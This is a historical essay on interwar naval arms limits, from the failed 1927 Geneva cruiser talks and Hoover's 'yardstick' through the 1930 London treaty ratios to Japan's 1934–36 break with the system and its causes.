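The American delegation proposed to extend the Washington ratio to the other types of ship. *Three Proposals*, a press report in Papers Past, gives the planned cruiser limits as 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Charles Evans Hughes had defended the same ratio in 1921 as a count of existing fleets, but the Americans could not defend it that way for cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American naval expert, admitted to reporters that the ratio did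 not match the smaller ships then in service, according to a dispatch held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain was much stronger in fairly new cruisers, while many of the American ones dated from the time of the war with Spain in 1898. A freeze would therefore have suited Britain, and to reach parity the Americans had to ask it to reduce its cruiser fleet or to wait while they built.

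The British again started from the 70 cruisers they thought their empire needed. To afford that many, they wanted most of them to be small. According to the government's summary in Hansard (1927), the official record of Parliament, they proposed a fixed limit on the number of 10,000-ton cruisers. Apart from some existing ships, all others would have 6-inch guns and displace no more than 7,500 tons, a figure the British later cut to 6,000 to keep total tonnage down. The Americans refused. They wanted a single limit on total cruiser tonnage and the right to build as many of the largest size as would fit within it.

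Late in the conference, the British and American delegations agreed on 450,000 tons each as a basis, as Time reported, but they still could not settle what each side might build with it. Suppose that Britain kept its 14 large cruisers and used the rest of its tonnage for 6,000-ton ships, while the United States built only the largest type:

| | 10,000-ton cruisers, 8-inch guns | 6,000-ton cruisers, 6-inch guns | All cruisers |
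|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 14 | 51 | 65 |
| United States | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Britain would still be five ships short of 70, and the United States would have more than three times as many of the ships that could win a cruiser battle. The Americans may never have meant to build 45, but their proposal allowed it. The Spectator (1927) reported that the British Cabinet had rejected equal tonnage because Britain had to use most of its allowance on small vessels, which would leave it with the weaker fleet.

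The Americans had practical objections to small cruisers. Time's *Cruiser Crux* says the main one was that a 7,500-ton limit would turn more than 40 fast British merchant steamers into potential cruisers. A liner could presumably carry 6-inch guns and face a small cruiser on fairly even terms, but not a cruiser with 8-inch guns. The United States also had few overseas bases, and the Washington freeze on island bases kept it from adding any in the western Pacific, so its cruisers needed large hulls to carry enough fuel.

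The American and British governments both said they wanted parity, but each defined it in a way that favoured itself. The Americans wanted equal total tonnage, with each country free to choose its ships. The British wanted equality in heavy cruisers, the more dangerous type, and as many small cruisers as their trade routes required, whether or not the United States built any.

Japan wanted a much lower total than Britain did. Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, said that he could have been happy with either of them if the other had been absent. On 19 July, Gibson reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* that the two senior British delegates had been summoned to London for about a week of consultations. The conference ended without a treaty about two weeks later.

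Time's *Again Disarmament* quotes John W. Davis, an American lawyer and former ambassador in London, as saying that the talks failed "because the ground had not been prepared". *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* adds that the governments afterwards concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise. Both explanations have some merit, since Hughes had arrived in Washington with a finished plan and politicians had overruled their admirals there. But preparation alone would not have removed the difficulty shown in the table. The Spectator's editors thought the Cabinet had been wrong to let the conference break down over it, because everyone agreed that the United States was not a likely enemy and could outbuild Britain whenever it chose.

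The failure of the Geneva conference did not set off a building race on both sides. Coolidge called for the cruisers that the United States would have built without the conference, while Britain announced that it would build only one of the three it had planned for the following year, according to Time.

### The yardstick

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and wanted a way to compare unlike cruisers without forcing either navy to copy the other. He proposed a formula, which newspapers called the yardstick, to convert each ship into equivalent tons of a standard ship. Gibson took an early version to Geneva that spring. American naval experts gave a copy to William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, and Time reported that the British had conveniently shelved it until after their general election. Ramsay MacDonald then took office as Labour prime minister and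 negotiated with Hoover's government through Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London.

Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, described the formula in a telegram of 11 July, published in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). It would take account of a ship's displacement, guns and age. He thought protection, speed and living space needed no separate treatment because they depended on those factors. This has some logic, since at a given weight a designer who adds armour usually has to give up speed or guns. Stimson did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety".

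A telegram of late July in the same State Department series made the proposal more exact. The standard would be a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, and every other cruiser would count for less according to its age and the size of its guns. Stimson gave no figures for these discounts and left them to the naval experts. In outline, the formula was:

equivalent tons = displacement × age factor × gun factor

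Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6-inch guns reduce a ship's value by 30% and ten years of age reduces it by a further 20%. A ten-year-old, 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns then counts as 6,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 3,360 tons, so three of them roughly equal one new 10,000-ton heavy cruiser.

Large discounts for old and small ships suited both governments in one respect, because Britain could keep more of these ships and the United States could match them with fewer new ones. Hoover wanted to reduce the cruiser programme that Congress had authorised, and Stimson hoped for a total of 200,000 to 250,000 equivalent tons by 1936. Stimson also proposed comparing the fleets as they would stand in 1936 instead of 1929, which he thought would suit the British better. The agreement therefore also needed limits on building in the meantime. Stimson told Dawes that Britain would practically have to stop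 building cruisers until 1936 if the United States was to reach parity.

MacDonald accepted most of this quickly. In his letter of 18 July (in Dawes, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*), he accepted parity in cruisers as measured by the yardstick, and equal tonnage in destroyers and submarines. He wrote that only the yardstick was still missing.

The British attitude had changed more than the figures. In August, Gibson recalled in a letter that Dawes sent on to Washington that at Geneva the Americans had never been able to get the British below 400,000 tons of cruisers, and that British demands had sometimes gone well above 600,000. MacDonald and his navy minister, A. V. Alexander, now said that the two navies would never fight each other, and that they only needed to know Britain's minimum requirements against other powers. Gibson concluded that a prime minister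 who ruled out war with the United States did not need an exact balance with its fleet and might accept an American lead in 8-inch ships. Dawes was less sure, because Alexander, encouraged by MacDonald, had objected at once when Dawes suggested 18 or more large cruisers for the United States and no more than 45 smaller ones for Britain.

By September the dispute had narrowed to three ships. The Americans wanted at least 21 heavy cruisers, and the British wanted them to have 18 and take smaller ships in place of the other three. The State Department records mention a substitute of about four cruisers with 6-inch guns, and a later British suggestion to put 6-inch guns on three 10,000-ton hulls. The American naval board saw no advantage in the second idea and thought that a 6-inch cruiser should displace about 7,000 tons. Four ships of that size would total 28,000 tons, which is less than the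 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers they would replace, but any yardstick that discounted the smaller gun would have given the Americans more than 30,000 tons.

### Why the governments published no agreed formula

The two governments never published an agreed yardstick, and neither seems to have given an official reason. Most likely, they no longer needed a yardstick. A general formula has to assign a value to every ship in both navies, but by September the politicians were arguing about three American cruisers and could bargain over those directly.

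Stimson had also warned in July that MacDonald's plan for developing the formula could cause conflict within and between the two navy departments. Any discount would have rated one navy's ships above the other's, and admirals on both sides would have had to defend it. A report in Papers Past's *Reduction of Sea Power* suggested that cruisers used mainly to police the seas would receive a low value compared with those suited to offensive warfare. Most of the cruisers Britain said it needed were for police work.

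In December 1929, according to Papers Past's *Powers Navy Strength*, the British journalist Hector Bywater claimed that by the American delegation's own yardstick the British navy was greatly inferior in every category except small cruisers. The Americans had introduced this formula to show that they could reach parity with Britain, but Bywater used it to argue that they were already ahead.

A formula would also have been hard to explain to voters. Dawes had said in a speech, reported in the Thames Star's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* (1929), that the public had to be able to read and understand the final document of the negotiations. The US Senate later approved the London treaty only on the understanding that no secret files, documents or agreements changed its meaning.

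### The tonnages of the London treaty

The five Washington powers met in London in January 1930. Time's *Brutal Parallels* reported that Stimson said he wanted a cruiser limit that would require the United States to enlarge its fleet slightly. In February he dropped the demand for 21 heavy cruisers. His new plan, described in a report in Papers Past, gave the United States 18 and Britain 15, and compensated Britain with 42,000 extra tons of small cruisers.

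The delegates signed the treaty on 22 April (full text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). It postponed building new capital ships until after 1936, apart from a few that France and Italy already had the right to build. Britain agreed to take five capital ships out of service, the United States three and Japan one, leaving them with 15, 15 and 9, the numbers the Washington timetable had set for 1936.

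Part III of the treaty, which bound only Britain, the United States and Japan, limited the other types. It called a cruiser with guns larger than 6.1 inches sub-category (a), and one with smaller guns sub-category (b). People soon called them heavy and light cruisers. Article 16 set these limits for 31 December 1936, in tons:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
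|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The treaty also limited the number of heavy cruisers, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

Both Britain and the United States had moved a long way since Geneva. Britain's total of 339,000 tons of cruisers was well below the 400,000 it had refused to go under. With 15 heavy cruisers and light ones averaging 6,000 tons, it could have about 47 ships instead of 70. The American total of 323,500 tons was higher than its opening proposal of 1927. The treaty also helped Britain with its patrols by letting navies build any number of ships of up to 2,000 tons, provided that they had no torpedoes,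 no more than four guns larger than 3 inches, none larger than 6.1 inches, and a speed of at most 20 knots. Such ships could do some police work but would be of little use in a fleet battle.

The treaty contained no formula for comparing heavy and light cruisers, but its tonnages imply a rate of exchange. Let w be the value of a ton of light cruiser, measured in tons of heavy cruiser. The two cruiser fleets are equal when

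180,000 + 143,500w = 146,800 + 192,200w

The United States has 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers and Britain has 48,700 more tons of light ones, so w = 33,200 / 48,700, or about 0.68. By this measure, three tons of light cruiser are worth about two tons of heavy. The next table shows the effect of valuing light cruisers differently.

| Value of a light ton | American fleet, in heavy tons | British fleet, in heavy tons | Which is ahead |
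|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 323,500 | 339,000 | Britain, by 15,500 |
| 0.8 | 294,800 | 300,600 | Britain, by 5,800 |
| 0.68 | 277,600 | 277,500 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 251,800 | 242,900 | United States, by 8,900 |

Under the London numbers, even a large disagreement about the value of a light cruiser shifts the balance by less than 5%, because most of each fleet is matched by similar ships in the other. An American who thought a light ton worth half a heavy ton and a Briton who thought it worth 0.8 of one could each believe that his own country had come out ahead. At Geneva, where one side might have had 45 heavy cruisers and the other 14, the relative value of light and heavy ships would have mattered a great deal.

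The treaty did state one rate, in Article 18. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light ones for each. If a heavy cruiser displaces 10,000 tons, a light ton is worth about 0.66 of a heavy one, close to the figure above. The number probably comes from the British total rather than from a yardstick. The negotiators seem to have subtracted the tonnage the Americans would have without the three ships from the British total and divided the remaining 45,500 tons by three. If the United States had used the option for all three, it would have had 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 of light ones, or 338,998 in all, two tons less than the British total.

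So the United States could choose between two kinds of parity. It could have three more heavy cruisers than Britain and 15,500 fewer tons of cruisers in total, or the same number of heavy cruisers and the same total tonnage. Neither option required anyone to measure the value of an 8-inch gun. The second also gave the Americans 45,498 tons of light cruisers in place of three heavy ones, much more than the roughly 28,000 tons discussed in September 1929.

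The parties could also move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the allowed tonnage of the receiving category. The United States could therefore add up to 14,350 tons of light cruisers or 15,000 tons of destroyers. Stimson had wanted the yardstick applied to these transfers, but the treaty counted them ton for ton.

Ship age, the other element of the yardstick, became a rule about replacement. A navy could normally replace a cruiser after 20 years, a destroyer after 16 and a submarine after 13, the same ages that Stimson had suggested in 1929. Ships from before about 1920 could be replaced sooner. A worn-out cruiser still used up as much of the tonnage limit as a new one of the same weight, but the navy knew when it could replace it.

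The treaty divided cruisers only by gun size. A light cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons, despite Britain's efforts at Geneva to set a lower limit, and Article 16 did not limit how many 6-inch guns it carried. The value of a ton of light cruiser therefore depended on ships not yet designed.

### Japan's four shares

Japan wanted a cruiser ratio of 10:10:7, as the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Naval Building Holiday* (1929) had predicted. The London treaty gave it 70% in light cruisers, just over 70% in destroyers and equality in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the type closest to a battleship. Across all four categories, Japan was allowed 69.75% of the American total.

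A single ratio would have forced one side to give way completely, so the negotiators set different ratios for different categories of ship. Japan got nearly the overall figure it wanted, and the Americans kept the 60% ratio where they cared about it most. However, the overall figure counts a ton of submarine as equal to a ton of heavy cruiser, and a Japanese admiral who planned to fight the American battle fleet had no reason to accept that.

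The building timetable softened even the 60%. The United States expected to finish 15 heavy cruisers by 1935. Under Article 18 it could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. During its life, therefore, the United States could have at most 16 of its 18 heavy cruisers in service:

| American heavy cruisers in service | American tonnage | Japan's 108,400 tons as a share |
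|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150,000 | 72% |
| 16 | 160,000 | 68% |
| 18 | 180,000 | 60% |

Japan would have more than 70% until the sixteenth ship was finished, and would fall to 60% only after a new conference, due in 1935, had a chance to change the terms. The Americans could tell the Senate that they had kept the ratio, and the Japanese government could tell its navy that the ratio would not apply in practice for several years. The compromise still caused a political crisis in Japan.

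### The clause for outsiders

France and Italy signed the treaty but did not join Part III. Italy wanted a fleet equal to France's, and France would not agree. Britain therefore had to accept a limit on its cruisers, destroyers and submarines while its two nearest naval rivals could build as many as they liked.

Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty allowed a party to exceed its limits if it decided that new construction by a country outside Part III had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two which categories it would increase, by how much and why, but it did not need their consent. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and all three had to consult.

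If Britain had responded to French building by adding 10%, or 19,220 tons, to its light cruiser tonnage, the United States could have added 14,350 tons and Japan 10,045, if "proportionate" means the same percentage. Both could have done so even if they had no quarrel with France, and the ratio among the three would have stayed the same.

The clause gave a worried government an alternative to leaving the treaty, and its partners would at least know the size of the increase in advance. But the party that wanted to build was the only judge of whether it needed to, and the clause set no maximum increase. The ceilings in Part III were therefore firm only as long as countries that had not accepted them chose not to build.

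## 1930–36: why the naval ratios collapsed

According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan's cabinet decided in November 1929 to seek 70% of American tonnage in the smaller warships as a whole, 70% in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, which was what Japan already had. At the conference, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's government got the first demand almost in full, but had to accept about 60% in heavy cruisers and a third less submarine tonnage. Hamaguchi wanted good relations with Britain and the United States and a smaller budget, and thought the treaty justified these concessions, but the navy's war planners disagreed.

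### The fight over the London treaty in Tokyo

Their leader was Admiral Kato Kanji, chief of the naval general staff, who opposed the policy of Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had accepted 60% at Washington. Costlow repeats an account that on the day of that decision Kato Kanji shouted, with tears in his eyes, that for him war with America had started. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew after 1922, particularly on the general staff, which drew up the war plans, while the navy ministry ran the service and its budget. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* shows the minister and vice-minister supporting the treaty in 1930 and the two heads of the staff opposing it.

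Kato Kanji said that Japan's honour and safety required a clear 70% in cruisers. Hamaguchi replied that a failed conference would start an arms race Japan could not win. In London, Stimson hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan. Hamaguchi then went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty quickly, and Kato Kanji gave way. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the decision caused a fistfight within the Japanese delegation in London.

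After the signing, the treaty's opponents turned to a constitutional argument. Japan's constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, and they claimed that the cabinet had usurped this power by accepting limits over the objections of the chief of the naval staff. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, took up the charge along with right-wing groups outside parliament. On this theory a cabinet could not accept any ratio the staff opposed, so the dispute was now about who had the authority to accept a ratio as well as whether it should be 60% or 70%.

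Hamaguchi won the argument when the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, approved the treaty. Japan ratified it on 2 October 1930. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Kawada (2004) argues in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930* that Hamaguchi and Kato Kanji disagreed about policy towards China and the United States as well as money and ships.

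After the treaty, the navy asked for 500 million yen and settled for less only after a public quarrel with the cabinet. Kato Kanji and his allies spent the next few years driving the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. The Seiyukai's leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, had opposed the treaty, but young naval officers still murdered him in May 1932, five months after he became prime minister.

### Manchuria and the demand for a common upper limit

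In September 1931 officers of the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without the cabinet's approval. Japan had promised at Washington to respect China's territory. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933, after the League refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria.

Delegates of the naval powers met in London in the autumn of 1934 to prepare for the next naval conference, due in 1935. Japan's representatives, Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo and Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, asked the other powers to replace the ratio with a "common upper limit", an equal ceiling on the tonnage of every navy. Saito Hiroshi, Japan's ambassador in Washington, told an audience in Philadelphia that the ratio system was inappropriate and that all navies should have parity under such a limit (*NO RATIOS*, press report, Papers Past).

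Everything depended on where the limit would be. An American official told the Senate in 1936, in testimony kept by the online archive ibiblio, that the plan would have changed 5-5-3 to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. For capital ships, the change from the Washington limits would have looked like this:

| Common limit (tons) | Britain and the United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 525,000 | No change | May add 210,000 |
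| 315,000 | Each gives up 210,000 | No change |
| 250,000 | Each gives up 275,000 | Gives up 65,000 |

The Japanese said they hoped for a limit low enough to require substantial cuts in their own fleet. That would have been real disarmament, but the British and American navies would have made most of the cuts.

Matsudaira also said that Japan would never build up to the limit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister’s Office* (1934) records that the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Americans this. Matsudaira thought it would make a tremendous difference in Japan if the other powers agreed to parity in principle.

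The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* records Simon's proposal for a new treaty. The treaty's preamble would acknowledge the parties' equal sovereign rights, and its terms would set maximum building programmes based on existing levels. Japan would get equality of status and the others would keep their lead. Matsudaira answered that Japan would not be satisfied with the shadow without the substance, and he doubted that his government could accept building programmes fixed by contract.

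Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, found it hard to see why a smaller navy should hurt a country's prestige. He pointed out that the American army was smaller than Japan's. The comparison was imperfect because no treaty limited the size of the American army.

### The notice of December 1934

Simon reminded Matsudaira that the Washington treaty did not oblige Japan to give notice by the end of 1934. Japan had to meet that deadline only if it wanted the treaty to end at the first possible date, two years later. Japan asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, which would have made the termination look like a common decision. None agreed, as Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*.

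On 29 December Saito delivered the formal notice, whose text is in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). In his covering note, he said Japan aimed to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as strictly as possible. He also denied that Japan meant to enlarge its navy. Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, but said the existing treaties had protected all their members (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*).

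The British and Americans disagreed about how to respond. The Americans wanted the Japanese delegates to go home empty-handed, because any concession would let the militarists say they had both ended the treaty and won a diplomatic victory. Robert Craigie, a British official, wanted to avoid the appearance of a common front with the Americans, which might weaken Japanese moderates. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald thought the Japanese needed no concessions, only proof that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end. He also implied to Davis that the Washington treaty was already dead.

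The American ambassador in Tokyo, Grew (1934), wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan would under no circumstances invite a naval race. The army and navy took about 47% of its budget, and he put its national debt for 1936 at nearly 10 billion yen, close to a year's national income. He predicted that Japan would propose a compromise once it saw that the Americans would not move on the ratio. Japan never proposed one, although he was right that it could not afford to match the United States.

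### Germany accepts 35%

Six months after the Japanese notice, Britain agreed to a new ratio with Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a few old battleships and no submarines, and in March 1935 Hitler had announced rearmament. On 18 June the two governments exchanged notes that allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth. The 35% limit generally applied to each category of ship. Submarines were the main exception. Germany promised to stay within 45% of British submarine tonnage but reserved the right to go up to 100%.

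Thirty-five percent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships is 183,750 tons, slightly more than the 175,000 tons France had accepted at Washington. Britain did not negotiate the figure with France, which protested.

The Anglo-German agreement limited Germany's tonnage to 35 percent of Britain's but set no fixed total. Once the Washington limits expired, 100,000 tons of new British warships would entitle Germany to another 35,000. The agreement also set no German limit in relation to France, Italy or the Soviet Union.

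A low ratio suited Hitler in 1935 because it allowed Germany to expand its navy. Germany had almost no modern fleet, and its shipyards needed years to reach 35%, so the ceiling barely constrained it in the meantime. Japan, by contrast, was already at its ceiling in several categories. When Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four months before the war, the German surface fleet was still well short of its limit, so the limit was never really tested in surface ships.

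### Why Britain and the United States refused an equal ceiling

The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. On 15 January 1936 Admiral Nagano Osami again proposed a common upper limit. The other delegations rejected it, and Japan withdrew.

Davis gave the American reasons that afternoon in a statement he sent home in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He said that the common upper limit would continue the ratio system "on the basis of parity" without considering what each country needed. All the delegations agreed that limits should give equal security, but in his view equal navies would prevent it. He argued that distance, coastlines, fortifications, land and air forces and the position of overseas possessions affected a country's ability to defend itself. Equal security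 could only mean each country being stronger than the others in its own waters, and a well-placed country with an equal navy would have far more than it needed for defence.

The argument against equal limits was that the United States had to divide its fleet between two oceans. Suppose it has 10 equal units and must keep 3 in the Atlantic, leaving 7 for the Pacific. Under a 10:6 ratio, those 7 meet 6 Japanese units and, by Lanchester's square law, win with √(7² − 6²), or about 3.6, left. Under a common limit of 10, they meet 10 Japanese units and lose, and Japan has about 7 left. Britain had even more to cover. In 1934 MacDonald told the Americans that Britain was in the front firing line and would bear the first attack in both the Pacific and European waters.

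The German agreement made Britain's problem worse. If the British fleet is 100, a German fleet of 35 and a Japanese one of 60 come to 95, so Britain could in theory match both. If Japan had parity with Britain, the two together would have 135. These totals leave out Italy, whose capital-ship limit was a third of Britain's.

Viscount Monsell, the minister in charge of the British navy, made a similar case to the conference, according to a report in Papers Past. He also objected to applying one ceiling to every country, because it would give a state with few resources and responsibilities the right, and perhaps the encouragement, to build a navy as large as its neighbours'. The Irish delegate said that if all powers could build to a common limit, the Irish Free State would have the same theoretical right. New Zealand's delegate calculated that the British Empire would lose about 40% of its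 naval forces, which is the cut needed to bring it down to Japan's level under a 5:3 ratio.

The Japanese reasonably replied that in a war the stronger navy would, they assumed, bring its whole fleet to the western Pacific, where Japan would face 10 units with 6. Monsell objected that a country could not strip its other territories of their defences. But the United States already kept most of its battle fleet in the Pacific, and neither government could prove what the other would do with its ships. If the Americans could concentrate their fleet in the western Pacific, Japan needed near parity to be safe, but if they could not, parity would give Japan command of the region.

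Japan's offer looked less even-handed because Matsudaira, speaking unofficially, thought his government would also favour continuing the freeze on island fortifications. Japan had obtained that freeze in 1922 in exchange for accepting a 60% ratio, so it would have kept the benefit of the old bargain while dropping its own concession. Davis instead offered to cut every fleet by the same proportion, which would have left the ratio intact.

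A Japanese spokesman, quoted in Papers Past's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*, blamed the breakdown on the other powers' refusal to concede equality. Japan's demand for an equal ceiling, a rule later negotiators often chose because it looked the fairest, ended the agreement.

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty with no tonnage totals and no ratios. It limited the size of ships and guns and required the parties to tell one another what they planned to build. The earlier Washington and London limits on total tonnage expired on 31 December 1936. The new treaty's limit of 14 inches for battleship guns depended on Japan's consent. A telegram in the State Department records shows that Britain prepared to ask for it in 1937. Japan declined, and the limit went back up to 16 inches.

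### Five explanations

Japanese officers resented the ratio partly because it ranked their country third. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, years of bargaining had by 1936 turned navies into measures of status as well as safety. If status was the whole cause, the Japanese government should have cared more about the principle of parity than about ships. Matsudaira's promise never to build up to the limit fits that explanation, but his rejection of Simon's preamble does not, because the preamble offered formal equality without changing the fleets. Resentment also cannot explain why the ratios collapsed when they did, since it was as strong in 1922, when Japan signed, as in 1934. The demand for parity, however, was new, because the treaty's critics had wanted 70% until 1930.

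One explanation for the collapse is Japan's expansion in China. A French newspaper quoted in Papers Past said that the real issue in January 1936 was whether Japan should be mistress of Asia. Simon told Matsudaira that Japan was proposing to end the whole system on which peace in the Pacific rested. Grew thought that influential Japanese wanted to dominate China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies one step at a time. If this was the cause, Japan should have begun to reject the settlement when it began to expand, and it roughly did. It invaded Manchuria in 1931, announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933 and renounced the naval treaty in 1934.

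Japanese expansion in China does not easily explain the collapse of the ratios, because the naval limits had not stopped the army. Japan took Manchuria while the ratio was in force, and the ban on new American and British bases made it harder for either country to interfere. An expansionist government therefore had good reason to keep the treaty. Japanese generals seem to have seen this, since according to the U.S. Naval Institute account, both they and diplomats warned the admirals against provoking foreign hostility and an arms race. But the army's success in China made it harder for any civilian to stand up to officers.

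Competition moved to the types of ship the Washington treaty left unlimited. According to Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers finished or under construction in 1927 and the United States had 155,000, although the treaty limited Japan to 60% of the American tonnage in battleships. Asada, whom Costlow quotes, writes that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

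The 1930 treaty closed most of the gap in the limits, and the system collapsed afterwards, which suggests that the gap did not destroy it. A country can also turn to uncounted weapons without leaving a treaty. Aircraft remained unlimited, so Yamamoto, who wanted rapid progress in naval aviation, could have had much of it under the existing rules. Leaving allowed Japan to build more carriers, but also the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*, of about 72,000 tons each. Hoffman dates the start of their design to 1934, the year Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The navy's leaders wanted more battleships, which the treaty had limited more effectively than any other weapon.

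In October 1934 the American and Japanese delegations debated whether improvements in ships and aircraft had upset the relative security established in 1922. Japan could have used this argument to ask for a new ratio, but it rejected ratios altogether.

**American underbuilding.** Between 1923 and 1932, by Hoffman's count, Congress authorised one aircraft carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, and it stretched out the work on most of them. Naval spending fell to about a sixth of its 1918 level. President Hoover did not ask for a single new ship. As a result, the ratio in service was quite different from the ratio in law. Aircraft carriers in 1936 show the difference:

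| | Treaty limit (tons) | In service (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | Under 85,000 |
| Japan | 81,000 | 79,000 |
| Japan as a share of the United States | 60% | Over 92% |

Franklin Roosevelt changed course in 1933, when he used economic recovery funds to start new warships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, with more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years. Congress still had to vote the money each year, but the Japanese could now expect their carrier strength to fall from over 90% of America's towards 60% without anybody breaking the treaty.

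This helps explain the timing, since Japan demanded parity about half a year after the act. But a government worried about American building should have held on to the treaty, which stopped the United States from going past 5:3. Kato Tomosaburo had made this argument in 1921. According to Costlow, he told colleagues that Japan would benefit from keeping the Americans and British "tied down" to 10:10:6, because their national strength was so much greater.

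The admirals who wanted to leave must have assumed that the United States would not use its freedom to build beyond the treaty limits. Grew reported that Japanese naval policy rested on the premise that the Americans would never even build up to treaty strength. He blamed this belief on the navy policy of the two previous administrations, the Depression and the apparent strength of American pacifists. American underbuilding therefore probably made leaving seem less risky, but it was not the motive, because Japan had wanted a 70% ratio long before Congress began to economise on the fleet.

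**Cheating and weak inspection.** With no inspectors, Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, according to Hoffman. If all 12 of its heavy cruisers had been that much overweight, Japan would have had at most about 144,000 tons, or 80% of the American limit instead of 60%. Hoffman adds that two American carriers were also 3,000 tons too heavy, and that Britain protested at how the United States modernised its battleships.

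Cheating does not seem to have destroyed the agreement. Neither Saito's note of December 1934 nor Davis's statement of January 1936 contains an accusation of cheating, and Davis said that the treaties had created a sense of security. The *Yamato*, the best-known supposed example, did not break the limits because, as Hoffman points out, Japan laid its keel in 1937, after they had expired. Hidden tonnage might have become a serious problem if the treaty had lasted longer, but Japan, which left, had itself cheated the most on cruisers.

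The evidence fits a combination of resentment, which gave the navy its aim, and American underbuilding, which made that aim look achievable. Since 1930, Japanese civilians had lost the ability to overrule the admirals. Hamaguchi had done it with the emperor's help and was killed for it. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, still opposed a large increase in naval spending and said he would do so even without a treaty. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in bed on 26 February 1936, six weeks after the walkout. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, an article in The National Interest by John Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College, describes these events.

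The economic case for limits had also weakened. In the 1920s most governments believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, spending beyond revenue, even on warships, appeared to be reviving the economies of all three powers. Roosevelt sent his chief of naval operations and a senior diplomat to London in 1935, whereas Hoover had sent two cabinet secretaries, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin did not take part. Britain and the United States had other plans if the talks failed, and by then Japan was asking for something neither would grant on any terms.

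### What the limits achieved

Japan walked out fourteen years after the Washington treaty was signed, a long time for an agreement among distrustful rivals. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, historians now generally agree that the system promoted international harmony and reduced defence spending, although navies still competed in design and tactics. Japan completed no new battleships during the building holiday.

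Japan probably saved the most. Its naval budget had risen from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, and Takahashi, then prime minister, told parliament that the conference would let the government cut military spending. The American saving is harder to establish. Hoffman, like Andrade, thinks Congress would not have paid for a large navy in any case, since it had rejected President Wilson's second building programme in 1919 and cut the budget again in 1920. He concludes that the treaties mainly restrained Japan, whose building fell to a postwar low in 1930 and 1931, when a cabinet committed to the limits was in power.

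Hoffman says that in 1922 Japan would have had about 55% of American capital-ship strength without any agreement, compared with 60% under one. This is a good argument against the claim that the treaties gave away an American lead. The argument is weaker for the 1930s, when Congress knew that another conference was coming and, as Costlow reports, hesitated to pay for ships that the next treaty might require it to scrap.

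### The closing window, 1936–41

Few people in Britain or the United States were alarmed in January 1936. The Los Angeles Times cheerfully announced a naval race. Naval correspondent Hector Bywater predicted in *THE WITHDRAWAL* (Papers Past) that Japan's withdrawal would inevitably lead the Americans to complete their building programme, and that they would have the world's greatest navy by 1942.

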